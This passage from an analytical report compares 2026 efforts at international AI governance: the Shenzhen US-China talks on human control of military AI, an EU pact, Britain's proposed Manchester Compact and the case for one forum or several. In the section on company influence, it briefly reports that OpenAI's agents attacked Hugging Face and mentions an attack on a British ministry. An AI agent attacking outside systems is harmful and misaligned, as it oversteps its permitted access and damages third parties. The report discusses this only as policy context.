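The agreement does not appear in any written statement from either government, and Bessent's wording varied, as quoted by The Straits Times. He first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and later that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. If an AI system chose a single truck as a target and a drone fired on it, the first version would require human involvement, but the second probably would not, because one strike is hardly a major operation. Both versions leave unclear whether a person must approve a decision or merely be able to stop it.

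Chinese state media gave a more general account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both accounts may be accurate, and the leaders may have discussed the military question without settling it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

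The Shenzhen agreement is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, and much harder to hold anyone to. In the earlier agreement, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in its written account of the meeting. That text is short and has no provision for verification, but officials and other governments can at least quote it.

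*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" after the trip and told Fox News that both governments wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This was a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He gave no details and said he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

The talks did not ease the competition over chips. The Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days earlier, and Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead. He argued that the military agreement had nothing to do with that race. This may be true of a rule about launching operations, since both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but it would be much less true of a rule that delayed new models.

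### The EU's push and Britain's compact

Democratic victories in the November midterm elections gave European officials new hope of a global agreement. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU was renewing its push because it expected a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies to help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw Congress as another place to discuss global governance, and her colleague Henna Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

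Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president conducts negotiations with other countries. A Democratic majority could give European officials allies in Washington, and perhaps a federal law compatible with the AI Act, but it could not negotiate with the EU on behalf of the United States.

EU governments have not agreed on what they would propose. *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* (UA.News) reports that Hungary's technology minister asked the EU on 1 December to start work on an international agreement. Hungary had earlier suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies that develop advanced models. Estonia's minister wanted attention paid to propaganda and autonomous weapons. Germany's minister said Europe had to catch up in developing models, and a government with that aim may not welcome a pact that slows everyone down.

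The EU's leaders have also held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin. Von der Leyen's account, reported by The Brussels Times, dealt largely with investment, computing facilities and how many businesses use AI. The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. So far the EU has announced an intention, with no draft text, date for talks or list of countries to invite.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December 2026. The G20 is made up of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in Macron's meeting, and 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records his plan to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027.

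10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four principles for AI. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit, with the technology kept away from bad actors.

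The planning is less advanced than the announcement suggests. Burnham and his team worked out the principles over the weekend before he presented them to MPs, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site relaying Politico. An unnamed Labour MP told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Officials did not expect a separate session on AI in Miami, where the war in Ukraine was likely to dominate.

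Some people in the British government favour having countries agree technical standards first, with companies largely policing their own compliance, and attempt a formal agreement on regulation later. The United States, China or both would probably resist the formal agreement. This order is realistic, but the first step would look a lot like the Seoul commitments unless somebody outside the companies checked the results. Andrew Strait, who worked at Britain's AI Security Institute until August, said fully developed standards would take years.

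The timetable is a problem by Burnham's own reasoning. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he told MPs the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit. A former British negotiator told Politico that G20 officials usually use their winter and March meetings to decide what they will try to agree. If Britain wants anything demanding in the compact, it has only a few months to persuade the American and Chinese governments to discuss it.

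### Do companies set the agenda too?

Companies have no vote in any of these forums, but they often raised the topics that officials then took up. On 16 September, von der Leyen endorsed the idea of slowing AI development, four days after Amodei published his essay proposing it. UA.News reports that the EU ministers' discussion in December followed new warnings from Anthropic. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before presenting his principles.

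Governments have good reason to listen to developers, who see the capabilities of new models first. But the companies also have a stake in the outcome. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. García Herrero points out that a slowdown that included China would preserve American companies' lead, and that Amodei's essay paired the idea with tighter export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering.

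These interests don't make the warnings false. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, and the AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, told Burnham that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. The attacks probably did as much as any executive to move the subject up the agenda. According to Politico's sources, an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in late November convinced Burnham that the danger was serious.

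### One forum or several?

The best-known analysis of this question, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), predates all of these efforts. In it, Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked at international regimes for trade, the environment and security to see when one central institution works better than many. They found that a central body could have more political weight and cost governments less to take part in, but could also be slow to set up, hard to change and vulnerable to capture by powerful members. They concluded that design mattered most, and that a badly designed central institution could be worse than none.

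They also expected AI governance to stay fragmented for some time, and recommended watching whether the forums began to coordinate on their own. The efforts of 2026 provide a test of whether this is happening.

| Effort | United States | China | What is in writing | What was only announced or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July | Could attend | Could attend | A mandate to discuss and summarise | Any rules |
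| US-China channel, September | Took part | Took part | Both governments' statements | Which incidents count |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Attended but didn't sign | Not listed as attending | A joint text with three sets of commitments | Deadlines and enforcement |
| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | Took part | Took part | General remarks about human control | The military agreement and "joint guardrails" |
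| EU pact | Not yet involved | Not yet involved | No text | Who would negotiate, and when |
| Manchester Compact | G20 member | G20 member | Four British principles | Standards, and any agreement on them |

One argument for a single forum is that it could give governments a common vocabulary. They already share some phrases, and Xi, Burnham and the speakers at the Security Council all talked about keeping AI under human control. But Bessent applied the idea to military operations, Burnham to AI systems that build their successors, and Xi to AI in general. They could all sign a statement supporting human control without agreeing on anything a developer or an army would have to do.

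The term "incident" is a more practical example. The AI Act, California's law, the US-China channel and the Paris Call all deal with incidents, but the last two don't define the term. A central body could write one definition and collect the reports. Five separate reporting systems would need ten agreements to share information directly with one another, but only five to share it through a central office. This is probably the best case for centralisation, because governments can share a definition without agreeing on how strictly to regulate.

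A single forum would also reduce forum shopping, in which governments or companies choose whichever venue suits them. The American government rejected a global scheme at the UN and proposed a private channel to China in the same week. China promotes the UN's role while building its own organisation. Companies can do this too. Google and Meta signed the White House accord, which lets the companies develop the audit standards, but not the Paris Call, which refers to standards from national authorities. Microsoft did the reverse. The two overlapping sets of promises allowed companies to choose the easier option, though none of them necessarily did so on purpose.

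Cihon and colleagues point out that forum shopping can also be useful, because it lets governments leave a forum that is stuck. In the 1990s, Canada and other countries frustrated with UN talks on landmines negotiated a ban outside those talks. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still changed what most armies do. The Paris Call was a similar attempt to get around a stuck forum, but landmines were an easier case. Many countries had mines of their own to give up, while few of the Paris signatories have a frontier developer to restrain.

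Following several forums at once strains small states, though the burden is hard to measure. A foreign ministry with one official working on AI would have had to follow the Geneva meeting, the Chinese organisation, the Security Council and the Paris meeting within about four months. In 2027 it faces the next AI summit, another UN dialogue and the G20 preparations. Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting, but most countries of its size did not. A single forum would be easier for these governments to follow, and the UN is the only one that has to admit them.

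The argument for several forums looks strongest when one government can block progress in one of them, because work can continue in the others. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could remove any sentence from the Manchester Compact. If France had needed American consent in November, the Paris Call might have been much weaker or might not have happened.

Having several forums also limits the damage one host can do. With the United States presiding over the G20, officials expected no separate session on AI in Miami, even though AI dominated much of the autumn's diplomacy. Britain will make it a priority in 2027, and South Korea, which hosted the AI summit in Seoul, is due to lead the group in 2028. In the meantime, a government that wants to discuss frontier risk can look for a more willing host. But moving between hosts is also how work gets lost, as happened to Seoul's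 risk thresholds.

The remaining advantage is room to experiment, which is mostly theoretical so far. The US-China channel could show whether rivals will report embarrassing accidents to each other, and the Paris repository could show whether companies will publish comparable test results. Both would be worthwhile experiments, but neither has produced public results yet, and no organisation is responsible for comparing them.

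There are some signs of the self-organisation that Cihon and colleagues described. The Paris signatories chose to build on the Seoul commitments and the existing network of institutes, and Burnham joined their meeting before taking similar ideas to the G20. Bessent took part in the New York, Paris and Shenzhen talks, so the American government at least knows what is happening in each. But this coordination is mainly among Western governments and their partners, and has little connection to China's organisation. A common definition or repository that leaves out Chinese developers would miss a growing share of the world's models.

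### Would a US-China deal leave everyone else to accept its terms?

García Herrero, an economist writing in a Brussels newspaper, uses the term "N-2 problem" for the position of every country except the two leaders, the United States and China. In the essay's scenario, those two manage their own incidents, each with a club of followers, while the EU regulates products it does not make. García Herrero doubts that Europe's rules will spread if neither leading power wants them.

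The complaint is partly justified. The two governments could define an incident narrowly, and companies would have little reason to record the smaller incidents that matter to a German website or an Australian health service. They could also trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, which would affect every country's security without giving the others a say. And if they agreed that neither would slow down, no other government could compensate.

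The usual reply is that an agreement without these two would leave out most frontier developers. BetaKit makes this point about the Paris Call, and Politico's reporting makes it about Burnham's plan. The point is hard to dispute for rules about how companies train or test models internally.

Neither argument settles who should write the terms, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows one way to combine the two arguments. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee that included other countries. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, and the final treaty included commitments on peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament talks. These countries got a better bargain than if the two governments had simply announced the terms, though still an unequal one.

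Other governments had influence in 1967 because the treaty needed their signatures. An AI agreement between the United States and China might not need them, since the two could inspect each other's data centres without anyone else's consent. To have influence, third countries would therefore have to offer something the two wanted. The Netherlands has chipmaking machines, the EU has a large market and a legal power to demand safety documents, and Britain has experienced evaluators. These assets are more useful together, but their governments are currently promoting a Paris Call, an EU pact and a British compact with different memberships.

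The two leading powers, the United States and China, have so far imposed very little on anyone. They have promised each other something like a hotline and, according to one American official, human involvement in some military decisions. García Herrero argues that neither government intends to slow down, and that China would be accepting a limit just as its advantages were becoming clearer. If that is right, a modest deal that both governments treat as sufficient is a greater risk to other countries than an ambitious one.
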